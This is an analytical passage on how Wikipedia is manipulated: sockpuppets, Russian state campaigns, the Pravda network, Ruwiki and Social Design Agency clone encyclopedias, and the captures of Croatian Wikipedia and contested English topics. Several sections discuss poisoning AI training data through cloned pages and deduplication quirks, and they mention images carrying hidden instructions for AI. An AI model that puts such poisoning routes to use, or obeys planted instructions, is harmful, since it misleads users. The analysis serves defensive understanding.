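Wikipedia's records identify almost 28,000 people as sockpuppet operators, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*. *FISSION* (2026), a study of bot-detection software, used a collection of about 3.3 million English Wikipedia accounts. Public investigations had identified 132,890 of these accounts (4%) as sockpuppets. Among accounts with at least ten edits, the share was 41%. Neither percentage is the share of sockpuppets on Wikipedia as a whole, because both depend on which accounts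 the collection includes and which of them volunteers have investigated.

Volunteers have identified 132,890 sockpuppets, but their records can't show how many they missed. The records would be the same if volunteers had caught 90% of sockpuppets and missed about 15,000, or caught 10% and missed about 1.2 million.

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. In principle, researchers could estimate the number of sockpuppet networks in the same way, using two separate searches. If one search found 100 networks, the other found 80, and 40 were found by both, the estimated total would be 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. But this assumes that networks found by one search are no more or less likely to be found by the other. A network that uses proxies, varies its writing and leaves articles alone after a revert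 will tend to escape both searches, so the estimate would be too low.

Detection software has the same gap as the models trained on past reverts, because its developers usually treat accounts that nobody has caught as honest. If the software flags an account that a skilled operator has kept hidden, a test on the same data may count that as a mistake. The data in *FISSION* also does not record which accounts shared an operator, so accounts from one network may appear in both the training and the test data. That would make it easier to score well than it would be against a new network.

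The known cases show that hidden account networks can last for years. Portland's subcontractor avoided full exposure for almost a decade, and the Woodard network might have lasted longer if its operators had stopped at 50 languages.

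## State campaigns and cloned encyclopedias

A sockpuppet investigation can show that one person controls a dozen accounts, but it may not show whom that person works for. This limitation matters most when the suspect is a government, which can pay contractors and wait years for results. A government that wants to influence Wikipedia can have people edit articles, publish material for other editors to cite, threaten volunteers, or copy the encyclopedia and change the copy. Sockpuppet investigations deal only with the editing.

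### Blocked editors of the article on the war in Ukraine

Few cases of illicit editing have a clear link to a state, according to *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, a 2022 study by Miller, Smith and colleagues. They considered edits from government network addresses perhaps the clearest cases. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, and the company CASM Technology published the study. The researchers looked for signs of a campaign in English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. They studied editors whom administrators had already blocked and did not search for new suspects.

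By March 1, 2022, 1,766 users had made 7,905 edits to the article. Administrators had blocked 89 of them, for reasons ranging from vandalism to copyright violations. Three were malfunctioning bots, which left 86 accounts to study. In 41 cases the block followed suspected sockpuppetry or a CheckUser investigation.

The 86 accounts had made 794,771 edits to 332,990 pages, an average of more than 9,000 edits each. The researchers mapped the accounts and pages as points, with a line from each account to every page it had edited. They kept only pages that at least two of the accounts had edited, which left 22,335 pages and 53,552 lines. Accounts that edit the same pages form clusters on such a map. One cluster, on Iraq, Libya and Islamic State, involved known sockpuppets. In another, three accounts had edited many of the same pages about airports and airlines.

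The researchers thought the map might reveal people who divide similar edits among several accounts, as some paid editors do. They quoted a sockpuppet investigation in which one account edited the iPhone 12 article and another made similar changes to the iPhone 13 article. Some people evidently split their edits this way, but phones and airports are unlikely targets for a Russian campaign.

In a second test, analysts examined the sources added by the blocked accounts, which had made 681 edits to the war article with links to 347 websites. They checked these sites against a list of state-backed outlets and a website that rates media bias, and judged the rest themselves. They found 22 edits with links to state-affiliated sites, and decided that 16 of those edits matched Kremlin narratives. Some made Western accounts sound less objective, and others inserted Kremlin press releases or a pro-Russian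 version of the region's history.

Those 16 edits are about 2% of the blocked accounts' edits to the article and 0.2% of all edits to it. The definition of a state-affiliated site was also loose. The list included Ukrinform, Ukraine's own state news agency, and TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet.

The researchers then drew a second map, which linked editors to the individual web pages they had cited and included editors who had not been blocked. Two sockpuppets that volunteers had caught appeared close together. Near them was an editor without an account, whom volunteers had not caught, who had added one of the same links in an almost identical edit. But Wikipedia's revision numbers indicate that the logged-out edit came first, so one of the sockpuppets may have been restoring a stranger's text.

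Across Wikipedia, the 86 accounts had added links to state-affiliated sites in 2,421 edits on 667 pages. The article on the 2014 Crimean crisis received 70 of these edits, and the article on the racing driver Daniel Ricciardo received 19. A list of traffic collisions received 243, the most of any page. Someone who records a bus crash in Russia may cite a Russian state agency just because it reported the crash.

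Miller and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared blocked editors with anyone else. State-affiliated links appeared in 3.2% of the blocked accounts' edits to the war article. If the other editors added such links at the same rate in their 7,224 edits, the blocked accounts would be no more likely than anyone else to cite these sources. Even a large difference would not show that a government was behind the edits, because a paid contractor, an official and a sincere supporter of Russia can all make the same edit.

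EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, alleges that Kremlin-aligned editors have coordinated since 2022 to change the birthplaces of hundreds of Estonians from "Estonia" to "Estonian SSR, Soviet Union". It also alleges that administrators locked the article on Kaja Kallas, a former Estonian prime minister, while it contained contested text. It names no accounts and gives no data. The new birthplaces suit the Kremlin's argument that Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily, but an editor could also prefer the name in use when a person was born.

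### Links to the Pravda network

A government can influence Wikipedia without editing it if it publishes enough material for other people to cite there. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish, in many languages, content from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counted more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014. Some editions of Wikipedia ban Russian state outlets as sources. A Pravda site can carry the same text under an unfamiliar address, so an editor who cites it may get around the ban without realising.

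DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, found the links through an automated search of Wikipedia's articles.

| Language edition | Links to the network | Share of all links |
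|---|---|---|
| Russian | 922 | 48% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30% |
| English | 133 | 7% |
| French | 28 | 1.5% |
| Bashkir | 28 | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 25 | 1.3% |
| Tatar | 25 | 1.3% |
| German | 19 | 1.0% |
| Polish | 17 | 0.9% |
| 35 other editions | 130 | 7% |

At most about one in 50,000 English articles contained a link. Bashkir and Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, had about as many links as French, although far fewer people write in them.

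DFRLab interpreted the timing of the links and their overlap between languages as signs of a strategy. Links became much more common after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, with bursts in particular months. But people also write more about a war once it has started, and the count does not show who added the links. Many links in the Ukrainian edition were in articles about the fighting, including articles on Russian military losses that used words such as "invasion". A Kremlin agent would have had little reason to write those articles. Most links in the study led to crimea-news.com, the network's earliest site, which may have been the easiest source to find on a local event in Crimea.

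Professional writers make the same mistake. ISD found 919 websites outside the network that had linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025. It examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% of those pages treated the network as a credible source. Only 3% explained that it was part of an information operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the sites that cited it as reliable. If their editors missed the problem, many Wikipedia volunteers probably did too, so the links on Wikipedia could have been added without Russian agents.

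DFRLab did not count how many links editors had removed, but an earlier clean-up shows that they can remove many once they recognise a source. In December 2019, a single editor proposed that English Wikipedia ban several disinformation sites. The community agreed to ban SouthFront and News Front, two pro-Kremlin outlets. Experienced editors then removed most references to these and related sites, according to European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*. The decision applied only to English Wikipedia, because each language edition keeps its own list of unacceptable sources.

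For training data, deleting the link matters less than checking the sentence it supported, because the usual cleaning discards footnotes anyway.

DFRLab asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the network's content, and none of their answers included a warning that it came from an information operation. Such tests mostly concern retrieval, and their results differ. ISD notes that some studies found chatbots repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while one of ISD's own studies found that chatbots rarely cited the network's pages. Both findings can be true because a chatbot may have got the same narrative from another source.

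### Russian files on Wikimedia Commons

In the summer of 2026, Polish media reported that Russia was doing something similar with pictures and video. *Czy sztuczna inteligencja powiela dezinformację?* (Lipczyński, 2026) relayed an expert's view that Russian propaganda had been placed on Wikimedia Commons deliberately, because AI developers train on the media library. Spider's Web published *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* ("Russia floods Wikipedia. A deluge of lies and disinformation", 2026).

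The reports go back to an interview that Marcin Żabiński, who heads a Polish institute and sits on a foreign ministry advisory council on disinformation, gave to the Polish Press Agency. The only measurement in it is his English-language search of Wikimedia Commons for "annexation of Crimea". More than 40 of the 51 results came from the Russian president's website or a television station in Sevastopol, according to Science in Poland's *Expert warns Russian content on Wikimedia Commons could influence AI*. That is a striking imbalance on an important subject, but Commons holds more than 140 million files, and one search is weak evidence about the rest. It also doesn't show who uploaded the files or why.

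Wikimedia Polska, the association that supports Wikipedia in Poland, gave a more ordinary explanation. Commons accepts only files that anyone may reuse, and the Russian president's website releases some of its photographs on those terms, so volunteers upload them as they would free photographs from any other government. The association saw no grounds for alleging documented, coordinated interference.

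This explains the search results without a secret campaign, although a government could choose a free licence so that others will spread its pictures. A proper test would list the accounts that uploaded the files and compare Crimea with other subjects where one side releases far more free material than the other.

Żabiński's point about captions is more relevant to language models. Each file has a short description, and a slanted one could affect how a model interprets the picture. He also warned that images could contain hidden instructions for AI systems, but gave no evidence that anyone had put such images on Commons.

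### Pressure on Saudi editors

A government can also target the people who write Wikipedia, and in some countries volunteers risk prison. Editors whom Miller and colleagues interviewed worried about harassment, which can include leaking an editor's personal information or tracking down relatives. One editor thought that a volunteer who accuses someone of working for a state is more likely to face sanctions than the person accused.

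On January 5, 2023, the campaign groups SMEX and Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN) alleged that the Saudi government had "infiltrated the highest ranks in Wikipedia's team in the region". SMEX is a digital rights group in Beirut, and DAWN is a Washington group founded by Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in his country's Istanbul consulate in 2018. The two groups cited unnamed whistleblowers and said the Wikimedia Foundation's own investigation had revealed the infiltration. The Foundation denied this the same day, according to AFP's *Wikimedia disputes activist claims of Saudi 'infiltration'* (2023).

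Both sides agreed that the Foundation had investigated editing in the Middle East and North Africa in 2022 and banned 16 users for life. In December, it had announced that users with "close connections with external parties" had worked together to advance those parties' aims. SMEX and DAWN took this to mean agents of the Saudi government. The Foundation replied that it had not found this in its investigation. It said some of the banned users "may have been Saudi", but that it did not know where they lived.

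The denial is narrower than the headlines about it because it covers only what the investigation found. The investigation could not establish where people lived, so it could hardly rule out that a government employed some of them. The Foundation also stood by its statement that outside parties had benefited from coordinated editing. But the groups' evidence came from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot check it, and the claim of infiltration remains unproven.

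The groups also alleged that Saudi Arabia had arrested two volunteer administrators, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, on the same day in September 2020, and had sentenced one to 32 years in prison and the other to eight for refusing to cooperate. AFP could not confirm the sentences independently. The Foundation's statement did not mention them, and the Saudi authorities did not immediately comment.

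If the allegation is right, the usual defences would help little. An administrator who gives in to threats works from the same computer and under the same name as before, so CheckUser would show nothing unusual. Other volunteers may stop writing about dangerous subjects, and articles they never write have no page history. Those articles would be missing from training data, much like the deleted study of AGRA, but there would be no saved revision to restore.

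### Ruwiki

Wikipedia's volunteers can resist all these methods. A government can avoid those volunteers by running its own encyclopedia, and it doesn't have to write it from scratch, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and alter the text. Programmers call such a copy a fork.

The best-known cloned encyclopedia is Russia's Ruwiki, which began in 2023 with articles copied from Wikipedia and has since expanded into other languages of the Russian Federation. The Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes how Ruwiki's editors then altered pages that matter to the Kremlin. Ruwiki calls the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, a "provocation". Its editors also removed material on how Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late mercenary leader, recruited prisoners to fight in Ukraine.

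Ruwiki is openly Russian, so a reader who knows what it is can allow for its bias. A developer can also exclude its web address from a corpus. Wikipedia's volunteers presumably wrote most of its text, which makes the altered passages harder to notice.

### The Social Design Agency's plan

The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company, planned encyclopedias that would conceal who ran them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have sanctioned the company for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. In 2026 someone, apparently hackers, leaked a collection of its files. Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian news site, was the first to report on some of them, and Bloomberg followed in June with a study of 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

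One proposal describes a reference site "cloned" from Wikipedia for Armenia. Staff would track which pages were read most and insert Russia-friendly material into them, including false claims that a leading politician had committed crimes. The agency predicted 5,000 visitors a day within three months. The file's metadata dates it to April 14, less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election on June 7.

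The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, published under the name of a prominent opponent of the Kremlin, translates a wider plan into English. It lists two "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany that already has more than 200,000 pages and one for Armenia with more than 50,000. Each month, for each knowledge base, staff were to edit 100 articles, make 100 images for them, and promote the edited articles in search engines 200 times through "behavioral factors", which in search marketing usually means clicks and visits, real or simulated.

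The last target is to "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles. Baker and Bengani report this as six platforms a month. The translation also includes the figure "500 per month" with no unit, so the plan may involve the same six platforms each month and 500 prompts or page submissions.

The agency could not have trained ChatGPT or Gemini in the usual sense, because only their developers can adjust the models' weights. Its staff could have asked chatbots questions that led them to look up the edited pages, but this would not have changed the models. They might have changed a model by rating its answers, if developers used the ratings, or by making the pages easy for crawlers to find and waiting for the next training run. The plan does not specify which method the agency intended.

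### How Bloomberg tested the files

Most of the files carry no SDA logo, so the reporters needed other evidence that they were real. European officials and researchers told them the files looked genuine, partly because some of the proposals resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. The resemblance supports the files' authenticity but doesn't prove it, since a forger could have studied the same documents.

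The stronger test used old records from the Domain Name System, which converts website names into network addresses. Other companies keep copies of these records, which a forger could not easily change. Screenshots in the leak showed 42 websites in the operation's publishing software. The records confirmed that all 42 had existed and that almost all had shared one network address in Russia, which also appeared in the leaked files. A forger would have needed to know about dozens of real sites on one server.

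The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info, which were all registered in January and shared a network address. Their pages were copies of Russian-language Wikipedia articles. The spyurk.cyou copy of the article on the Armenian diaspora left out the original's mention of the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The sites make it likely that the plan was more than a sales pitch. It is odd that the agency was still proposing an Armenian clone in April, but it may have been proposing an expansion.

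Other evidence connects the clones to a wider group of sites. SNG-Media's news sites credited pictures to spyurk.cyou, even though the pictures were available elsewhere. Such credits can make an unknown reference site look established. A leaked brochure describes SNG-Media as working with the SDA, and CheckFirst (2026) found from network addresses that the SDA had taken control of SNG-Media's hosting by May.

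### Targets and results

These checks support the claim that the agency made the plan and that somebody built at least part of it, but they do not show that the agency met its targets. Even if it had, 100 edits a month would come to 1,200 a year, or 0.6% of the German database. The rest would be unaltered text, there mainly to make the site look like an encyclopedia.

Later reports often described the plan as if it had already been carried out. dev.ua's *Russian intelligence services are trying to poison artificial intelligence and Google data* described the 200,000 German pages as about 200,000 websites. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* referred to more than 50,000 clone websites. Media.am reported that the Armenian clone contained more than 50,000 edited pages, although the plan gives that figure only as the number of pages in the database.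 Editing them all would take more than 40 years at the target rate.

The agency's own reports of success also call for caution. In one, it claimed 10.6 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a mansion in Marseille, compared with about 1.1 million for articles debunking it. View counts don't show whether anyone believed the story. The writer also had a reason to choose flattering numbers, because the report went to Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official who discusses funding and approvals in the leaked chats.

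Pashinyan won the election decisively. The hosting company suspended the three clones on June 9, two days after the vote. Nobody knows how many votes he would have won without the clones, so his victory does not prove that they had no effect. But the plan gives no example of a chatbot that changed its answers, and it lists training AI platforms only as a target.

### Why clones escape review but lack standing

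A clone gives its operator control over the text. If Corbel Dyeworks published its own copy of Wikipedia's article with "four" in place of "fourteen", no volunteer could revert the change or tag the sentence as doubtful. There would be no public page history to compare and no account to investigate. The operator also wouldn't have to spend months building up accounts that it could lose in a sockpuppet investigation.

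An edit to Wikipedia immediately benefits from the site's audience and reputation. A clone starts with neither, so its operator has to find readers, which is why the SDA's plan sets targets for search promotion as well as for editing. The leaked files do not seem to give a price for this promotion, but JAMnews reports that another SDA project, a fake research centre in Israel, cost 1.5 million roubles a month to run, and that spreading its content and paying influencers cost another 3 million.

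A clone also gets out of date. According to dev.ua, Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, said this is why "forks usually don't have long-term success." This is a serious problem for a site meant to replace Wikipedia, but it matters less to an operator who needs a site for one election or wants to change the account of a 1991 event.

The difference in standing between Wikipedia and a clone is larger for training data. Dataset builders who download Wikipedia's snapshots have no reason to look for a clone, so its pages can enter a corpus only through a web crawl. Their copied encyclopedic style would then help them pass a quality filter.

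Removing near-copies could then favour a clone. If the software keeps the most recently crawled version, as Olmo 3's pipeline does, a cloned article with one altered paragraph could replace an unaltered copy from another website. The clone would not replace the article in the separate Wikipedia file, and Olmo 3's English-only crawl would exclude both the German project and the Russian-language sites about Armenia. Other developers collect text in many languages and may use different rules.

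Publishing in Russian also limited what the Armenian clones could have achieved, because crawlers can find a great deal of other Russian text about Pashinyan and the Soviet Union. The same number of altered pages in Armenian would have made up a larger share of the Armenian text available for training a model, but would have missed the many readers who search in Russian.

A clone also depends on its host. One company's decision took all three Armenian sites offline, whereas removing a hidden account's work from Wikipedia can require hundreds of separate reverts. Still, any crawler that visited the sites before June 9 may have a copy. Ruwiki has official backing and has been online for several years, so crawlers have far more chances to collect its pages. A developer who wants a lot of Russian text might include it without knowing that editors had rewritten parts of it.

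## Groups of editors that take over articles or whole language editions

A group that gains control of a genuine Wikipedia edition also gains its readers and reputation, which a clone starts without. The group doesn't need sockpuppets or paying clients, because Wikipedia leaves most decisions to the volunteers who keep turning up. Nationalist administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. Historians and campaign groups have also accused editors of taking over particular subjects on English Wikipedia. Those accusations are harder to judge, because editors who agree with one another can look much like editors who are working together.

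### How a few allies can outlast everyone else

Suppose five admirers of Corbel Dyeworks have one account each, and nobody pays them. They sincerely believe that the article makes too much of the 1987 fire, so they move the mention of the fire from the opening paragraph to the end of a long section. One other editor objects and moves it back.

English Wikipedia generally forbids an editor from reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours. Five editors working together can therefore make 15 reverts a day, while a lone objector can make only three. On the talk page, editors are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, but five people who answer every message within the hour can make a lone opponent look unreasonable. The opponent may also not have time to keep replying.

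Editors also decide which sources count as reliable. If the five persuade a few others that the newspaper cited for the figure of fourteen deaths was careless, they can remove the footnote, and then the sentence because it has no source. Anyone who restores the sentence would then be breaking the rules.

If one of the five becomes an administrator, that person can block the objector or lock the page. On English Wikipedia, administrators are not supposed to use these powers in their own disputes, and there are enough administrators that another will probably notice if one does. On an edition with ten administrators who are friends, the objector may have nobody to appeal to.

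### How a group gained control of Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003 as one of several national editions that split from an older Serbo-Croatian one. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with 15 people, most of whom had edited the Croatian or Serbian edition or worked across many editions.

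The most important post was bureaucrat, a volunteer who can appoint administrators. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that for a time the Croatian edition had practically only one active bureaucrat, so people became administrators by getting on well with that person's circle. A second leading administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the site as the general view.

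This administrator also installed two friendly CheckUsers. According to a steward, one of them eventually fabricated technical data to support a claim of innocence. The group used sockpuppets to rig elections, and one administrator, Kubura, had about 80. The CheckUsers who should have caught these accounts owed their posts to the group, but the administrators kept opponents out by using their powers rather than sockpuppets.

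The edition had no procedure for removing an administrator and no written policy on blocking. One editor likened the administrators to "medieval lords". Kharazian and colleagues heard that an administrator had blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, calling the complaint hate speech. Another interviewee's additions on gay rights were repeatedly removed for supposed faults in language or style. Many editors left, which made the group's majority more secure.

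### What readers of the captured edition learned

The clearest example is the Croatian edition's article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran the camp and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' figures, which Wikipedia's neutrality policy forbids.

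Another article claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because the Poles had committed genocide against Germans, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The group also used far-right news sites to denigrate liberal politicians and activists.

Most articles on the Croatian Wikipedia were not distorted in this way. In 2011, Kubelka and Šoštarić asked specialists to compare 250 randomly chosen articles with their counterparts in Croatia's national encyclopedia. The specialists rated 91% of the Wikipedia articles as neutral and 2% as clearly not neutral. The study came early in the group's rule, but it shows why random sampling is a poor way to find this kind of damage. If an edition with 200,000 articles had 500 badly distorted ones on the war and its aftermath, a sample of 250 would contain, on average, less than one of them.

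The group held power on Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020, long enough for more than a hundred monthly snapshots of the site. A developer who took text from any of them would have got the group's version of events, and Wikipedia tends to be a large part of the available text in smaller languages.

### How the group lost control

The takeover was publicly known. In 2013 a Facebook page began to publicise the worst articles, newspapers covered the story, and Croatia's education minister told students to avoid the site. Jimmy Wales said complaints about bias there were "nothing new". Editors raised the problem on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the editions discuss shared issues, but for years this led to no action.

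In November 2020, a discussion on Meta-Wiki ended with Kubura being banned from every Wikimedia site. The Record attributes the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation, but *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) attributes it to volunteers. Several other administrators lost their powers in March 2021, and editors who had given up began to return.

The Foundation's own assessment appeared that June, after most of this had happened. An anonymous outside expert, a native speaker of the language, described the case as "project capture", by analogy with state capture, in which a private group takes over a government's institutions for its own ends. The expert found that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The report's recommendations were to rebuild the edition's rules, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and explore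 merging them all back into one.

The report also criticised the wider movement, because its discussion system had failed to fix the problem and no adequate alternative existed. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's trust and safety work, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risk of splitting one language among several editions. Smallbones gave the volunteers all the credit for this case but thought the report might shorten the next case to three or four years.

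The recovery was only partial. The number of people making at least five edits a month was more than 200 between 2020 and early 2022, but had fallen to about 135 by July 2024. New administrators added rules on their own conduct, but a blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022. One of these administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left too little time to write the rules the edition needed.

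### Why the neighbouring editions held out

According to the expert, the takeover happened because the split into national editions had sorted editors by political outlook. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split, and neither was completely taken over. Kharazian and colleagues compared the four editions to find out why.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month |
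|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

They first asked which editions were worth capturing. Nationalists had little use for the Serbo-Croatian edition because it doesn't belong to any one nation, even though it looks like the easiest target, with more than 11,000 articles for each active editor. An editor of the Serbian edition called it a place for "outcasts". Another interviewee said it had the fewest readers of the four editions, but the table shows twice as many devices for it as for the Bosnian edition. Its lack of national appeal therefore probably protected it more than a small audience did.

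The Croatian and Serbian editions were about equally attractive targets for takeover, and the researchers attribute their different outcomes to two features of how volunteers ran them. One was openness. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This brought in people of differing views before anyone had firm control of the site, although a determined group could easily have exploited it. One editor remembered liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50".

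The other was formal organisation. The Serbian edition had written rules for appointing and removing administrators. Voters needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to rig an election with new sockpuppets. Its editors also had Wikimedia Serbia, a registered charity with partners and public events. The charity doesn't control the articles, but because of it, more outsiders would have noticed a takeover.

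In the researchers' model, an edition worth capturing is at high risk if its leadership is both closed and informal, at medium risk if only one of these is true, and at low risk if neither is.

The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the four editions was taken over, so almost any difference between it and the others could explain why. Because the Serbian edition was both open and formal, it is impossible to tell which feature mattered more. It also had far more editors, partly because more people speak Serbian. The praise for its institutions came largely from people who had helped to run it, and two former Croatian administrators did not reply to the researchers. According to The Record, the Foundation's report also pointed to possible far-right editing on the Serbian edition.

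A stronger test would rate many editions on openness and rules before checking which ones had problems. Candidates include the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, where editors have complained of similar abuses. In the Azerbaijani case, a few people allegedly made decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups while articles on the Armenian genocide drifted towards denial. That complaint ended in 2019 with the removal of one administrator.

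### The bans on Chinese Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation intervened directly in Chinese Wikipedia in September 2021, when it permanently banned seven mainland Chinese users and removed administrator access and other privileges from 12 more, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). It also warned 12 users about canvassing, which means alerting selected people to a discussion or election to sway the result. The investigation concerned Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unofficial group of almost 300 users.

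Maggie Dennis, a Foundation vice president, said that the "infiltration" had led to physical harm to some users. She distinguished people who sought trusted positions to advance an agenda from people already in such positions whom outsiders could threaten or exploit.

The group replied that the Foundation had produced no evidence and had given the banned users no chance to respond. It also asked whether the complainants were political opponents who favoured independence for Hong Kong or Taiwan. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the Foundation kept its evidence private, presumably to protect the people who had supplied it. The Croatian volunteers argued their case in public, which took years but left a record that anyone can check.

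### The Holocaust in Poland

English Wikipedia has too many administrators for a small group to control it, but a few persistent editors might still dominate one subject. Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue in *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* that this happened to articles on Poland under Nazi occupation. The two historians allege that a group of committed editors spent a decade promoting a version of history favoured by Polish nationalists. In their account, the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had helped to save Jews, and insinuated that most Jews supported Communism.

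The historians examined dozens of articles and hundreds of related pages, including talk pages and arbitration cases, according to The Panther's *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia’s historical accounts*. They used the articles to show problems in the text, and the related pages to show how a few people had kept those problems in place. They did not allege state involvement, and Chapman University's *Research Reveals Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* describes the editors as having no ties to any government.

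A reviewer in The Signpost accepted that the essay had shown systematically misleading coverage. Editors it criticised denied distorting anything on purpose. They argued that the essay presented ordinary disagreements over sources as a plot and echoed the complaints of a banned opponent who had harassed them. The harassment could be a good reason to distrust an account of the editors' motives, but it has no bearing on whether a sentence in an article matches the book in its footnote, which anyone can check.

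The Arbitration Committee opened a case in March 2023 and ruled on May 20. Bri (2023), in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*, reports that the committee acknowledged acting in response to the essay but said it would judge only editors' conduct, not what had happened in Poland. The committee also confirmed that manipulating sources is a matter of conduct, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee*. It can therefore punish an editor who misrepresents a historian without deciding which historian is right.

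The committee barred three editors from the subject. Two faced allegations like those in the essay, and the third had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. All three could appeal after a year. A majority voted against banning one of the accused from the whole site, despite finding repeated violations. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2023) adds that the committee blocked another party as a sockpuppet while the case was open.

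The ruling may have affected sources more than people. Under a new restriction, once someone removes a source that falls short of academic standards, nobody may restore it without first getting agreement in a public discussion. Administrators can enforce this by protecting pages or blocking editors, as Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* sets out. The restriction removes the advantage a group gets from outnumbering its opponents in reverts, but it doesn't help if the group also outnumbers them in the discussion.

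### Israel and the Palestinians

Organised campaigns on both sides have tried to influence articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In 2008 the Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian site, published leaked emails from a campaign linked to CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. The emails advised supporters to edit unrelated articles until they became administrators, and then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five people received lifetime bans. In 2010 two Israeli right-wing groups openly ran a course on editing Wikipedia, which one organiser described as a way to "show the other side".

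In September 2024, Jewish Insider reported that volunteers from Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition, had used Discord to list pages for editing and share instructional videos. A cautious estimate put the group's work at 260 edits to 114 articles. Pirate Wires, a media company, made a much larger claim, that a coordinated group had altered thousands of articles to turn opinion against Israel. The estimate covers only edits that investigators could connect to the Discord group, so the true number may be higher, but most of the changes alleged by Pirate Wires would need other evidence of coordination.

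The Arbitration Committee has sanctioned editors on both sides. In early 2024 it banned three people involved in a pro-Israel campaign, one of whom had been telling the others what to edit and how to vote. That December it banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others for canvassing. In January 2025 it barred eight more from the subject, six of them pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. As in the Polish case, it ruled on their behaviour, not their opinions. The six-to-two split doesn't measure how much misconduct each side commits, because the committee mainly examines editors whom others report.

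Special rules make it harder to win by persistence. Newcomers can't edit these articles, and other editors may make only one revert a day across the subject. Five allies still get five reverts to a single opponent's one, but no one can keep reverting all day. In 2025 the committee added a penalty for people who edit little else, which limits them to making a third of their edits on the conflict.

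Critics see the results as proof that pro-Palestinian editors have won. They cite the article that editors renamed "Gaza genocide" in July 2024 after two months of debate. Wales called it one of the worst entries he had seen in a long time, because it stated a disputed charge as fact. Defenders say the title came out of an open discussion and that Wikipedia should follow the sources even when the conclusion offends people. Campaign groups, including the Council on American–Islamic Relations, accused Wales of trying to censor the article.

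Other language editions have drawn opposing complaints. Klein said in 2024 that the distortions were on Hebrew Wikipedia, which had changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on the West Bank. The World Jewish Congress alleged in March 2026 that administrators of Arabic Wikipedia had dismissed neutrality as a "Western concept" and blocked people who used neutral wording. If true, this would be closer to the Croatian case than anything on English Wikipedia is. But the Congress is an advocacy group, and checking its claims properly would require the block records.

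### The ADL's reports and the House inquiry

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, alleged a "multiyear campaign by bad-faith editors" in its report *Editing for Hate*. The ADL singled out about 30 editors and argued, based on comparisons with other groups, that they were unusually active and contacted one another unusually often.

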